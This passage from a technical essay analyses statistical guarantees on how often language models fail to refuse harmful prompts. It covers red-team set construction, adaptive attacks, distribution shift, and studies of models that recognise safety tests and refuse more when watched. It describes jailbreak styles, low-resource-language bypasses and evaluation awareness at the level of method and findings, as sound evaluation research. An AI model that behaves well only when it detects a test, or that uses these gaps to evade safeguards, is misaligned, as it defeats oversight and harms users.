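Gastpar and colleagues prove a more general limitation. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and data distribution. If a class of models has VC dimension *d* and the training set has at most *d*/2 examples, no estimate based only on the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight. For a sizeable share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, any such estimate will be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more. The theorem does not apply to a held-out test, because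 the test uses additional data.

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about whether particular PAC-Bayes and compression bounds fall under the theorem. For refusals, whether it applies depends on the set of candidate models. An 80-bit file can describe at most 2^80 models, and a set of that size has a VC dimension *d* of at most 80, so 10,000 prompts are far more than *d*/2 and the theorem does not apply. If the candidates include every setting of a chat model's weights, the theorem almost certainly applies. A tight bound then requires assumptions about the training algorithm or the prompts, and nobody has established suitable ones for safety training.

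### Reusing the test set

A held-out limit is valid for one model fixed before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 300 prompts and releases one that never complies. If every version has a true non-refusal rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 64%. The developer would then claim a limit of 1% at 95% confidence for a version that passed by luck. If the versions tended to fail on the same prompts, this chance would be lower, but the problem would remain.

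When the developer fixes the list of *N* candidates before testing, the test can account for the selection by replacing δ with δ/*N* (the Bonferroni correction), just as when choosing among models on a training sample. If the chosen model never complied, the limit becomes ln(*N*/δ)/*n*. A 1% limit then requires about 600 prompts for 20 candidates and just under 1,000 for 1,000 candidates, compared with 300 for a single model. This removes most of PAC-Bayes's advantage in selection, at least for a fixed list.

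Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, apply this correction to guardrails that consist of a general-purpose model and a system prompt. They generate *N* candidate system prompts from training data, then use separate certification data to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit at δ/*N* on each candidate's missed-attack rate. They keep the candidate that lets through the largest share of harmless requests among those whose limit is below a chosen threshold. If no candidate qualifies, the method returns nothing. A developer could choose among versions of a chat model in the same way, using over-refusal to measure usefulness.

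The correction fails when test results influence later versions. A developer who reads the prompts that got through, trains on similar ones and tests again is partly training on the test set. Correcting for the number of versions tested is then not enough, because different results would have led to different versions. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, 20 rounds could lead to about a million possible versions. Correcting for all of them takes about 1,700 prompts for a 1% limit, which is still feasible. Reading the failed prompts reveals far more than one bit per round, so the possible versions can't be counted this simply.

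Jawad and colleagues handle this case with a method called Guess-and-Check, which restricts what information the search receives from the certification data. For each new candidate, the method first computes a limit from the training data. If that limit is too high, it rejects the candidate without using the certification data. Otherwise, it computes a second limit from the certification data and checks whether the training limit is higher. If it is, the method releases the training limit, revealing only that the check succeeded. If the check fails, the method releases a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out. In experiments on four datasets, including prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information, the selected guardrails consistently stayed within the target rate on separate test data.

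PAC-Bayes is still the more flexible option after a developer has inspected every prompt and result, if the final change fits in a short file. For a large model with no such file, the practical solution is to collect new prompts for the final test and hide them from the developers.

### Bounds for a single prompt

A different line of work bounds the probability of a harmful response to one given prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's sampling as the only source of chance. The Clopper–Pearson method works here too. The developer sends the same prompt many times and counts the harmful responses. If all 3,000 responses are harmless, the upper limit for that prompt is 0.1%.

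Their main contribution is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. They treat all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token, with a probability given by the model. Their algorithm searches for harmful branches, guided by a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless responses, and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, so the bound holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level. If the direction is a poor guide, the search is less productive, but the bound is still valid.

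In four experiments with a budget of about 1,000 tokens each, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. The Clopper–Pearson lower limits were therefore zero, and the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The tree search usually found a positive lower bound, the highest being about 1.3 in a million. Three of the experiments used a crude test of harm, counting a response as harmful if it contained any term from a short list. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a related verifier that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response to one prompt has a desired property. It labels the prompt safe or risky only once both bounds fall on the same side of a chosen threshold.

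The non-refusal rate is the average of these per-prompt probabilities over the certified distribution. A positive lower bound for one prompt proves that the model can produce a harmful response, but it barely constrains the average when that prompt is one of millions. Sending one prompt 1,000 times can give the same upper limit of 0.3% as sending 1,000 different prompts once each, but only the test with different prompts limits the non-refusal rate. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending their tree search to distributions of prompts for future work.

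## Are red-team prompts an independent sample?

Red-team prompts are rarely an independent sample. PAC-Bayes bounds and held-out tests both assume that each prompt is a separate draw from one distribution, but developers usually make red-team prompts by rewriting a much smaller set of harmful requests. They may also find prompts by attacking the model they are training, or use public prompts that the base model has already seen. Each practice can make a certificate far too optimistic.

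### How researchers build red-team sets

Egida, part of which Lamb and colleagues used to certify judges, was built from 2,949 harmful requests. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, took these from nine public datasets, checked them by hand and removed near-duplicates with MinHash, which detects overlapping wording. They then rewrote each request in 20 attack styles, for example by putting it in the past tense or inside Python code. With the originals, this gave 61,830 prompts, or about 21 per request. Some of the nine datasets also contain requests taken from one another, so pooling them adds fewer new requests than their sizes suggest.

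*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used language models to write most of the WildJailbreak dataset. GPT-4 generated 50,050 harmful requests, then GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote them as jailbreaks, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each time. The paper drew these tactics from about 16,850 real user prompts that had produced harmful responses from an earlier model, Tulu2-7B. Classifiers removed off-topic and low-risk results, leaving 82,728 jailbreaks, an average of fewer than two per request.

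Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote descriptions of 510 harmful behaviours for *HarmBench*, guided by AI companies' usage policies. An attack method turns each behaviour into prompts, and some methods keep revising a prompt until the target model complies, so the prompts can differ from one target model to the next.

None of these teams drew its prompts at random from a larger population. A developer can get an independent sample by drawing prompts at random from the finished set, but the certificate then covers only that set, and the developer could test the model on all of it instead. For a certificate to cover new prompts, we have to treat the existing prompts as the sample and assume that they resemble independent draws from some wider source.

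### Many variants of a few requests

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, made by writing 100 variants of each of 100 seed requests. If the model complies with one variant of a request, it will probably comply with others. The within-seed correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the response to one variant tells us nothing about the response to another, and 1 if all variants of a request get the same response. With *n* prompts and *m* variants per request, the average compliance rate varies as much from sample to sample as it would with

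*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. If ρ is 0.5, this effective sample size is 10,000/50.5, or about 200. Using only 10 variants per request would already give 182, so the other 9,000 prompts add very little. Even with unlimited variants, the effective sample could not exceed 100/ρ, which is 200.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but a high correlation is plausible. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested how 20 kinds of rewording affect refusals. When the requests were phrased as questions, six of eight models complied 2 to 13 percentage points less often. The topic of a request mattered much more. Two Claude models refused almost everything in 24 of the 44 categories, while in some other categories most models rarely refused. Safety training could also increase the correlation, since a model that has learned to refuse 99 variants of a request will probably refuse the hundredth.

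The effective sample size is an approximation based on variance, and no theorem lets us substitute it for *n* in a PAC-Bayes bound. It also requires ρ, which we cannot estimate from a sample in which the model never complied. We can avoid both problems and get a rigorous bound by treating each request as one data point. Its loss is the fraction of its variants that get the model to comply, which lies between 0 and 1, so the usual theorem applies with *n* = 100.

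The table shows the resulting limits when the model refuses everything. The PAC-Bayes column uses the 80-bit adaptor from the earlier examples, and the held-out column assumes that the requests are new to the model.

| Data point | Sample size | PAC-Bayes limit | Held-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Effective sample (approximate) | 200 | 29% | 1.5% |
| Each request | 100 | 50% | 3.0% |

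The PAC-Bayes limit suffers more because the adaptor's 63 nats are now spread over 100 data points instead of 10,000.

A held-out test can also mislead if the developer splits the prompts at random. With 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts held out, each request would have about 10 variants in the test set and 90 in the training set. The model could then pass even if it refused only requests it had been trained to refuse. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues avoided this by giving the training and test parts of Egida different topics and attack styles.

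Clustering probably had little effect on the published Egida certificates for judges. The human-labelled part of Egida contains 1,000 prompts chosen at random from the full set, and Lamb and colleagues used 792 of them. A uniform draw of 792 prompts would include about 700 different requests. Counting requests instead of prompts would, by a rough calculation, raise the best judge's limit from 36% to between 37% and 38%.

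### Prompts found by attacking the model

Red-teamers often test a model, report the prompts that worked, wait for the developer to retrain it, and start again. Suppose they do this for ten rounds, each time keeping 1,000 prompts that get past the current version, and the developer trains the next version to refuse every prompt found so far. The final version refuses all 10,000. If its adaptor takes 80 bits, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 0.7% on its non-refusal rate. But if the red-teamers run an eleventh round under the same rule, they will keep only prompts that get past the final version, so its non-refusal rate on those prompts will be 100%.

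The formula fails because the prompts in each round depend on how the model responded in earlier rounds. The proof holds only if the distribution of prompts stays the same throughout, but red-teamers change their search whenever the model changes. Some training methods adapt the attacks automatically. Mazeika and colleagues describe one that generates new attacks four times during training, and contrast it with an experiment that used a fixed list of harmful prompts.

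Selecting prompts that succeeded does not always make them dependent. For their preference training, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept the prompts that drew unsafe responses from the original version of each model. That version was fixed, so whether one prompt passed the filter did not affect the others. If the prompts were independent before filtering, they remain independent afterwards. However, the filter narrows the certified distribution to prompts that got past the original model, so a certificate would not account for new failures on prompts that the original model refused.

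### Prompts the base model has already seen

If the certification prompts were in the base model's training data, the prior depends on the sample and the bound is invalid.

As an extreme case, suppose a base model memorised refusals to all 10,000 certification prompts during pretraining. It needs no further training to refuse them, so the KL divergence is zero and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.08% on the compliance rate. Yet the model might comply with 20% of new prompts. The formula misses this because the KL divergence measures only what changed during fine-tuning, and the memorisation happened earlier.

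General knowledge of the subject is still allowed, as Lamb and colleagues stress, but knowledge of a particular request is a problem, even if the base model was never trained on the certification prompt made from it. AdvBench, an older public collection, supplied 520 of Egida's 2,949 requests, and so roughly 18% of its prompts. If a base model had learned to refuse the AdvBench requests, rewording them would not make the resulting prompts independent of the model.

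Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination, because they cannot search the training data. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the judges' training data. BeaverTails became public in 2023, before Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were released, so contamination was possible, but there is no evidence of it. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes many existing safety benchmarks as contaminated or saturated.

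A developer could restore the bound's validity by treating the contaminated base model as learned from the sample, but its weights would then add billions of bits to the description length. Certifying with requests written after the base model's training ended avoids this increase.

### Bounds for dependent prompts

Several PAC-Bayes theorems allow dependent data. The chromatic bound of Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, starts from a graph in which a line joins every two data points that depend on each other. The next step is to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour then marks an independent set. If this takes χ colours, the bound is

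kl( *r(Q)* ‖ *R(Q)* ) ≤ (χ/*n*) [ KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln( (*n* + χ) / (δχ) ) ].

The full theorem can use a fractional version of χ, which is sometimes smaller. In the example with 100 requests, all 100 variants of a request need different colours, so χ is 100 and the sample again counts as 100 data points. The limit is 51%, almost the same as when we treat each request as one data point.

The chromatic bound is more useful when prompts share templates as well as requests. Suppose a developer draws 100 requests and 100 templates at random and combines every request with every template. We can split the resulting 10,000 prompts into 100 sets, each using every request and every template once. The sample still counts as only 100 independent prompts, but the limit now covers new requests in new templates.

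Applying the theorem to Egida shows how much depends on what we want to certify. The figures below are new calculations for an 80-bit adaptor that refuses every prompt:

| What the limit covers | Sample counts as | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts treated as independent | 61,830 | 0.1% |
| New requests in the same attack styles | 2,949 | 2.5% |
| New requests in new attack styles | 21 | 96% |

The last row is generous, since it treats the attack styles as random draws from some population of styles, whereas the researchers chose them.

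Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues point out that this approach is hard to use on ordinary text, where the dependencies are unknown. Red-team developers can apply it more easily because they can record which request and template produced each prompt. The records would not show less obvious links, such as two requests that paraphrase each other.

*PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) gives results that apply to adaptively collected prompts. It uses the same kind of martingale argument as the token-level bounds. Here the argument applies to the probability that a model complies with the next prompt, given everything collected so far. If that probability is the same at every step, the PAC-Bayes bound keeps nearly its usual form. In adaptive red-teaming, the probability changes as the search changes, and the paper gives other inequalities that bound its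 average over all the steps.

These inequalities give looser limits. With 10,000 prompts, no compliances and the 80-bit adaptor, the limit rises from 0.7% to about 6.6% with the Hoeffding–Azuma version and to about 1.9% with the Bernstein version, which uses the small variance of rare events.

But these limits cover only past stages of the search. In the ten-round example, they bound how often the final model would comply if the red-teamers repeated each earlier step, drawing new prompts aimed at the same earlier versions of the model. They do not cover prompts aimed at the final version, so even with a limit of 1.9%, attacks in an eleventh round could succeed every time. A token-level martingale bound likewise covers only the contexts already in the data.

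Martingale bounds do not solve the problem of clustered prompts. Once the sample contains several variants of a request, the next prompt may be another variant of it. The bound then describes how the model handles new variants of old requests, which may be weak evidence of how it handles new requests.

Red-teamers may also stop collecting when they run out of successful attacks, so the sample size depends on the results. According to the survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), Haddouche and Guedj proved a time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound for martingales. A time-uniform bound holds for every sample size at once, so it remains valid whenever collection stops, although it covers only the steps already taken.

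A newer bound uses "effective sample size" in a different sense. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) study training on a weighted mixture of real and model-written conversations. Their effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it falls when a few conversations carry most of the weight. A set of 10,000 equally weighted prompts has an effective sample size of 10,000, even if all of them are variants of one request.

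### Drawing new prompts after training

The table compares the repairs.

| Repair | Clustering | Adaptive collection | Contamination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each request once | Yes | No | No | Much smaller sample |
| Chromatic bound | Yes, including shared templates | No | No | Much smaller sample, and records of how each prompt was made |
| Martingale bounds | No | Past steps only | No | Looser limit |
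| Use requests written after pretraining | No | No | Yes | New requests |
| Draw new requests after all training | Yes | Yes | Yes | New requests and new judgements |

Only the last repair fixes all three problems, but it also removes the main reason for using PAC-Bayes, because the new sample can serve as a held-out test. Showing that the model complies with at most 1% of harmful requests would take 300 new requests, with one prompt for each, and the model would have to refuse every prompt.

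The new requests still have to be independent of each other. If ten people write 30 requests each, requests by the same person may resemble each other, so a cautious calculation would use a sample size of ten instead of 300. Independence is easier to achieve with model-written prompts. A developer can fix the generator, its instructions and the filters, then produce each request and its jailbreak version in a separate run. The runs are independent as long as the generator's input does not include its earlier outputs, which developers sometimes add to avoid repetition. The certificate then applies to the distribution of prompts that this pipeline produces.

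If an attack method adapts its prompts to the target model, the developer has to rerun the attack on the finished model with behaviours not used in training. Each behaviour counts as one data point, however many prompts the method tries, and its loss is 1 if any prompt succeeds. The bound then applies to that attack method with that number of attempts per behaviour.

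## What is left of the guarantee when real misuse differs from the red-team prompts?

The guarantee puts no limit on failures under real misuse unless the developer assumes something about how far that misuse differs from the red-team prompts. The certificate covers only the distribution the red-team prompts were drawn from, so it would still be valid for a model that refused every red-team prompt but complied with every harmful request from real users. In experiments, refusals sometimes carry over well to new prompts and sometimes fail badly, and a developer cannot tell which will happen from the red-team results alone.

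### Three measures of the difference

Let *S* be the certified distribution and *T* the distribution of harmful prompts that real users send. The starting point is the 0.7% limit from the running example, in which a model with an 80-bit adaptor refuses all 10,000 training prompts. The inequalities below are standard results, but the calculation applying them to refusals is new. If the assumption is true, they hold with certainty, so the original certificate's 95% confidence carries over.

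The simplest measure is the *total variation distance*, TV. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that *S* and *T* give to any one set of prompts, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. The prompts with which the model complies form one such set, so

rate on *T* ≤ rate on *S* + TV.

If the total variation distance between the red-team prompts and real misuse is 0.3, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.7% to about 31%. The extra 30 points come entirely from that distance, so a shorter adaptor or a million more red-team prompts would not remove them.

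The *density ratio* is the number of times more likely a prompt is under *T* than under *S*. Suppose this ratio is at most *B* for every prompt that *S* can produce, and that a share *η* of real misuse consists of prompts that *S* never produces. Then

rate on *T* ≤ *B* × rate on *S* + *η*.

If the ratio is at most 10 and 5% of misuse falls outside *S*, the limit is 12%. A better certificate, with a certified rate of 0.07%, would lower the limit to 5.7%, but no certificate could lower it below 5%, because that share of misuse is outside *S*.

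The third measure is the KL divergence, this time between two distributions of prompts instead of two distributions of models. If we replace each prompt with a single bit that records whether the model complied, the two distributions cannot become easier to tell apart. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it gives

kl( rate on *T* ‖ rate on *S* ) ≤ KL(*T*‖*S*).

If the divergence is one nat, the rate on real misuse can be as high as about 33%. If it is a tenth of a nat, the rate can be as high as 7%. If *T* contains any prompts that *S* cannot produce, the divergence is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the rate.

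The table applies all three to the same four shifts. In the first, real misuse comes from only 37% of the certified prompts, for example because users care about a few topics. In the next two, one topic becomes more common and the others shrink in proportion.

| Shift | Limit from TV | Limit from density ratio | Limit from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse comes from only 37% of *S* | 64% | 1.9% | 33% |
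| One topic grows from 1% to 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| One topic grows from 0.01% to 1% | 1.7% | 70% | 3.9% |
| 5% of misuse is of a new kind | 5.7% | 5.7% | None |

The limits differ because each measure captures different information about the shift. In the first row, no prompt becomes more than 2.7 times as common, so failures can't become more than 2.7 times as common either. A TV of 0.63 alone would also allow a shift that puts all the new weight on prompts that the model answers. In the third row, one small topic becomes 100 times as common, and the density-ratio bound must cover the case where all the failures are in that topic, even though it makes up only 1% of misuse. Since all three limits are valid, a developer who knew all the distances could use the lowest.

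Keeping the limit at or below 2% would require a total variation distance of at most 0.013, a density ratio of at most 2.9 with no new prompts, or a KL divergence of at most 0.008 nats.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for domain adaptation

The fourth approach comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one distribution and have to work on another. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2012) introduced an early PAC-Bayes bound for this problem in *PAC-Bayesian Learning and Domain Adaptation*. Their 2013 version is

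rate on *T* ≤ rate on *S* + *dis* + *λ*.

The bound applies to a posterior that may spread its probability over many models. *Disagreement* is the probability that two models drawn from the posterior respond differently to the same prompt, and *dis* is the difference between the disagreement on *S* and on *T*. The last term, *λ*, is the error rate on *T* of the best possible posterior for *T*, plus the probabilities, on *S* and on *T*, that a model drawn from that posterior and one drawn from ours respond differently.

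With one deployed model, both draws give the same model, so *dis* is zero and *λ* must account for the whole shift. This makes the bound circular. Whenever the deployed model complies with a prompt, either the best candidate also complies or the two respond differently, so *λ* is at least as large as the rate we want to bound. If the best candidate refuses everything, the inequality becomes "rate on *T* ≤ rate on *T* + twice the rate on *S*", which is always true and so puts no limit on the rate on *T*.

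In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016) call the reliance on *λ* a major weakness and replace it. Their new bound is

rate on *T* ≤ ½*d* + *β* × *e*^(1−1/*q*) + *η*

where:

- *d* is the disagreement on *T*. A developer can measure it without knowing the right responses.
- *e* is the joint error on *S*, the probability that two models drawn from the posterior both err on the same prompt.
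- *β* measures the divergence between the distributions. It is an average of the density ratio over *S*, and a larger value of the parameter *q* gives more weight to the largest ratios.
- *η* covers the region that *S* never reaches. It is the share of *T* in that region multiplied by the worst error rate that any candidate model has there, so it is at most the share itself.

When two models respond to the same prompt, their errors can be split into disagreements, where exactly one model errs, and joint errors, where both do. The developer can measure disagreements on *T* directly, so only the joint errors have to be inferred from *S*.

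For a single model, *d* is zero and *e* is the ordinary non-refusal rate on *S*. As *q* grows without limit, *β* becomes the largest density ratio and the exponent becomes 1. This recovers the density-ratio bound, which gives the same 12% under the same assumptions. A smaller *q* helps when large ratios are rare. In the third row of the table, *q* = 2 lowers the limit from 70% to 12%, though total variation still gives a lower limit.

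Germain and colleagues designed the bound to guide training. In their learning algorithm for linear classifiers, they treat *β* as a setting to tune and ignore *η* because *η* does not depend on the model. This is reasonable for finding a good classifier, but a certificate needs actual values for both.

### Why the distances are unknown

No calculation on red-team prompts can show how far they are from real misuse. This problem is common in domain adaptation theory. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists about two dozen groups of results and marks two-thirds of them, including both Germain bounds above, as having a term that nobody can estimate in the usual setting. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) extends PAC-Bayes adaptation bounds to more than two classes and also notes that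 most assumptions in this area are untestable in practice.

Training a classifier on a sample of real misuse can show that real prompts are distributed very differently from red-team prompts, but it cannot show that the two distributions are close, which the certificate requires. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, using equal numbers of each. If it is right with probability *a* on new prompts, TV must be at least 2*a* − 1, so 90% accuracy would mean a TV of at least 0.8. If the classifier does no better than guessing, TV could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

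Counting prompts doesn't work either, because almost every prompt is unique and even large samples from *S* and *T* may have hardly any in common. The developer could instead sort prompts by topic and language and compare how common each group is in *S* and *T*. The resulting ratios are valid only if real users within each group write as the red-teamers do, which is the most doubtful assumption.

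Refusals do have one advantage over most problems in domain adaptation, because we already know that the right response to a harmful prompt is a refusal. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) points out that adapting to a new distribution can be impossible, even under strong assumptions, without labels for the new examples. A developer with a sample of prompts from *T* can run the model on it, have the responses judged, and compute a limit for *T* directly.

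An extension of the theorem by Zhu and colleagues gives a bound for reasoning models on a new distribution. It needs a sample from that distribution and a model chosen without looking at the sample. The description length of the adaptor then drops out of the formula. With 1,000 new prompts and 64 responses to each, the guaranteed refusal rate is 4.8 percentage points below the measured one. This is a held-out test, and the exact binomial limit is tighter: if the model refuses all 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of non-refusal is 0.3%. Neither calculation uses the certificate for *S*.

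Even a sample from today's misuse will not contain requests that nobody has thought of yet. A red-team set from last year cannot include a request to exploit a software flaw that became known this week. Such requests have no counterpart in *S*, so we have to assume in the bounds that the model complies with all of them. The true compliance rate on these requests may be much lower, but we can find that out only by experiment.

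### Refusals in other languages

Language is a useful test case because researchers can change it without changing the request. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) paired 100 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks with Somali translations checked by a native speaker. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters responded to every prompt once in each language, under the same English system prompt. A Claude model labelled nearly all the responses as refused, complied or unclear.

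| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in English | Complied in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points, but compliance rose far less, and for Aya it fell. The models replaced most of the lost refusals with text that was incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. When Dahir gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts, Llama and Aya answered helpfully only 2% of the time and Qwen never did. Much of the apparent safety in Somali therefore exists because the models can't write Somali. Gemma, the best of the four at Somali, wrote all nine of the harmful answers that were coherent passages mainly in Somali.

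Llama complied with none of the 100 English prompts. If we treat those prompts as an independent sample, this gives a held-out upper limit of 3.0% on its compliance rate. On the same requests in Somali, its compliance rate was four times that limit. The limit covers only English prompts, so the Somali result doesn't contradict it, but a developer who applied it to Somali users would underestimate how often the model complies.

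A larger study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), tested three open-weight models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Arabic, Korean and Hindi, and 43.9% in a group that includes Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. In that last group, Qwen2.5-7B refused 28.8% and Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3%. The study counts refusals instead of compliance, so unintelligible text may again account for some of the drop.

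The drop from the first group to the second is only nine points, so refusals carried over fairly well between languages that are common on the web. But even a nine-point drop is far larger than a limit of 0.7% would allow.

Aziz and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in well-represented languages, and it still separated them in most of the others. Harmful prompts scored lower along this direction in those other languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. The models had apparently learned a distinction that generalised much better than their refusals. A simple classifier built on Gemma's activations reached balanced accuracies of up to 93% and 90% on two other multilingual safety benchmarks. The equivalent classifiers for Llama did worse, at 77% and 71%, even with one calibration example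 per class.

These results also show how pessimistic the worst-case bounds can be. Suppose 5% of real misuse is in languages that the red-team prompts leave out, and the rest matches the certified distribution. The density-ratio bound adds five percentage points for the missing languages. If the model complied with 12% of prompts in those languages, as Llama did in Somali, they would add only 0.6 points. But the 12% was measured on one model in one language, and no theorem extends it to other models or languages.

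### New prompts, old jailbreaks and real misuse

Guard models can become much less accurate when prompts use new wording and come from new sources. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones, many of which disguise a harmful aim as research or ordinary business. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for a guard that labelled only 56% of the public prompts correctly.

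The comparison mixes changes in detection with a change in the kind of prompt, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless and nearly all of the new ones are harmful. A guard that calls most prompts safe would do better on the public set for this reason alone. The published totals let us roughly separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop reflects weaker detection of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts in the public set.

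The cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is less clear. The guard may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them to evade guards, and some are ambiguous. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a vendor database, which a human moderator might also allow. Lamb and colleagues certified error limits of 22.6% or lower on BeaverTails for five fine-tuned guards, including a version of Qwen3Guard. An error rate of 66% on disguised prompts would not contradict a limit of this kind, but it shows that the limit would be of little use to someone who faces such prompts.

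The certified distribution includes the system prompt, so changing the instructions around the prompt is also a shift. Young gave five guards the same test with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most stable under new instructions even though its accuracy fell most on new prompts, so robustness to one kind of shift is poor evidence of robustness to another.

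Data on real misuse are much scarcer. The test included several hundred jailbreak prompts collected from real use in 2022 and 2023. Taken together, the ten guards missed 46% of these. They missed 8% to 24% in the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard public benchmark, and 74% to 88% in the main categories of prompts newly written to evade guards.

These figures describe guards, not a chat model's refusals. Collected jailbreaks are also not a random sample of misuse, because people tend to share prompts that worked, while many real users probably just ask for what they want. Nobody seems to have published how often a chat model fails to refuse requests in a random sample of real harmful ones.

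Companies that run chat services could draw such a sample from their logs, but they would first have to find the harmful prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 300 means screening about 300,000. A judge would have to do most of this screening, so the sample would contain only the misuse that the judge can detect. If the judge misses 10% of harmful prompts, the limit for real misuse has to be 10 percentage points higher, because the model might comply with every prompt the judge missed. Those prompts are also likely to be the disguised ones, which the model may be least likely to refuse.

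### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond differently because it detects that it is being tested. Test prompts often differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the request, such as their formatting or the lack of earlier conversation. Test detection is therefore a form of distribution shift in which the model responds to the difference between *S* and *T*.

In the extreme case, a model recognises every test prompt and refuses it, but complies with every harmful request in real use. The PAC-Bayes bound and the held-out test would both give it an excellent certificate that is valid for the test distribution. If a model can tell test prompts from real ones 90% of the time, TV is at least 0.8 by the classifier argument above, and the total-variation bound on the failure rate is at best about 81%.

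*EvalDetectBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how well models detect evaluations, describes how a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A red-team result could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote that it might be undergoing a safety test in 10.9% of its responses to a set of safety prompts. It refused in 79.8% of those cases, a higher rate than when it mentioned no test. The paper presents this as a correlation. Blatantly harmful prompts may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse, in which case the awareness would have no effect of its own.

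If the model would have complied in all of those cases had it not suspected a test, its overall non-refusal rate in use would be 8.7 percentage points higher than in the test. This is an upper limit only on the effect of awareness that the model puts into words, and a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. When they presented harmful requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. The framing made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons on HarmBench prompts, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. They conclude that benchmark results overstate how safely models behave in use. The framing experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because calling a request hypothetical is also a common way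 to persuade a model to comply. But it does show that rewording a prompt without changing the request can shift the non-refusal rate by far more than the margin in a tight certificate.

Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's ability to detect tests, its change in behaviour and the ease of controlling that change were only weakly related. Of 15 correlations between such measures, one was significant. A developer therefore cannot correct the certificate by measuring how well a model detects tests. A more direct approach would be to make the test prompts resemble real ones, for example by replaying harmful requests from real conversations with their original context. This would bring the certified distribution closer to real misuse and leave the model fewer cues for telling tests from real use.

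## What does an average guarantee say about someone who keeps trying?

An average guarantee only weakly limits the chance that someone who sends many random prompts will get a harmful response, and it doesn't limit that chance for someone who searches for a prompt that works. Suppose a model complies with 0.1% of harmful prompts from the certified distribution. Someone who independently draws 1,000 of these prompts gets at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Under the 0.7% limit from the running example, this probability could be as high as 50% after 100 attempts and 99.9% after 1,000.

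### The same average, different failures

The table compares three models that all have a non-refusal rate of 0.1%. The middle columns give the chance of at least one harmful response.

| How the failures are spread | 1,000 different random prompts | One random prompt, sent 1,000 times | Chance that a prompt that worked once works again |
|---|---|---|---|
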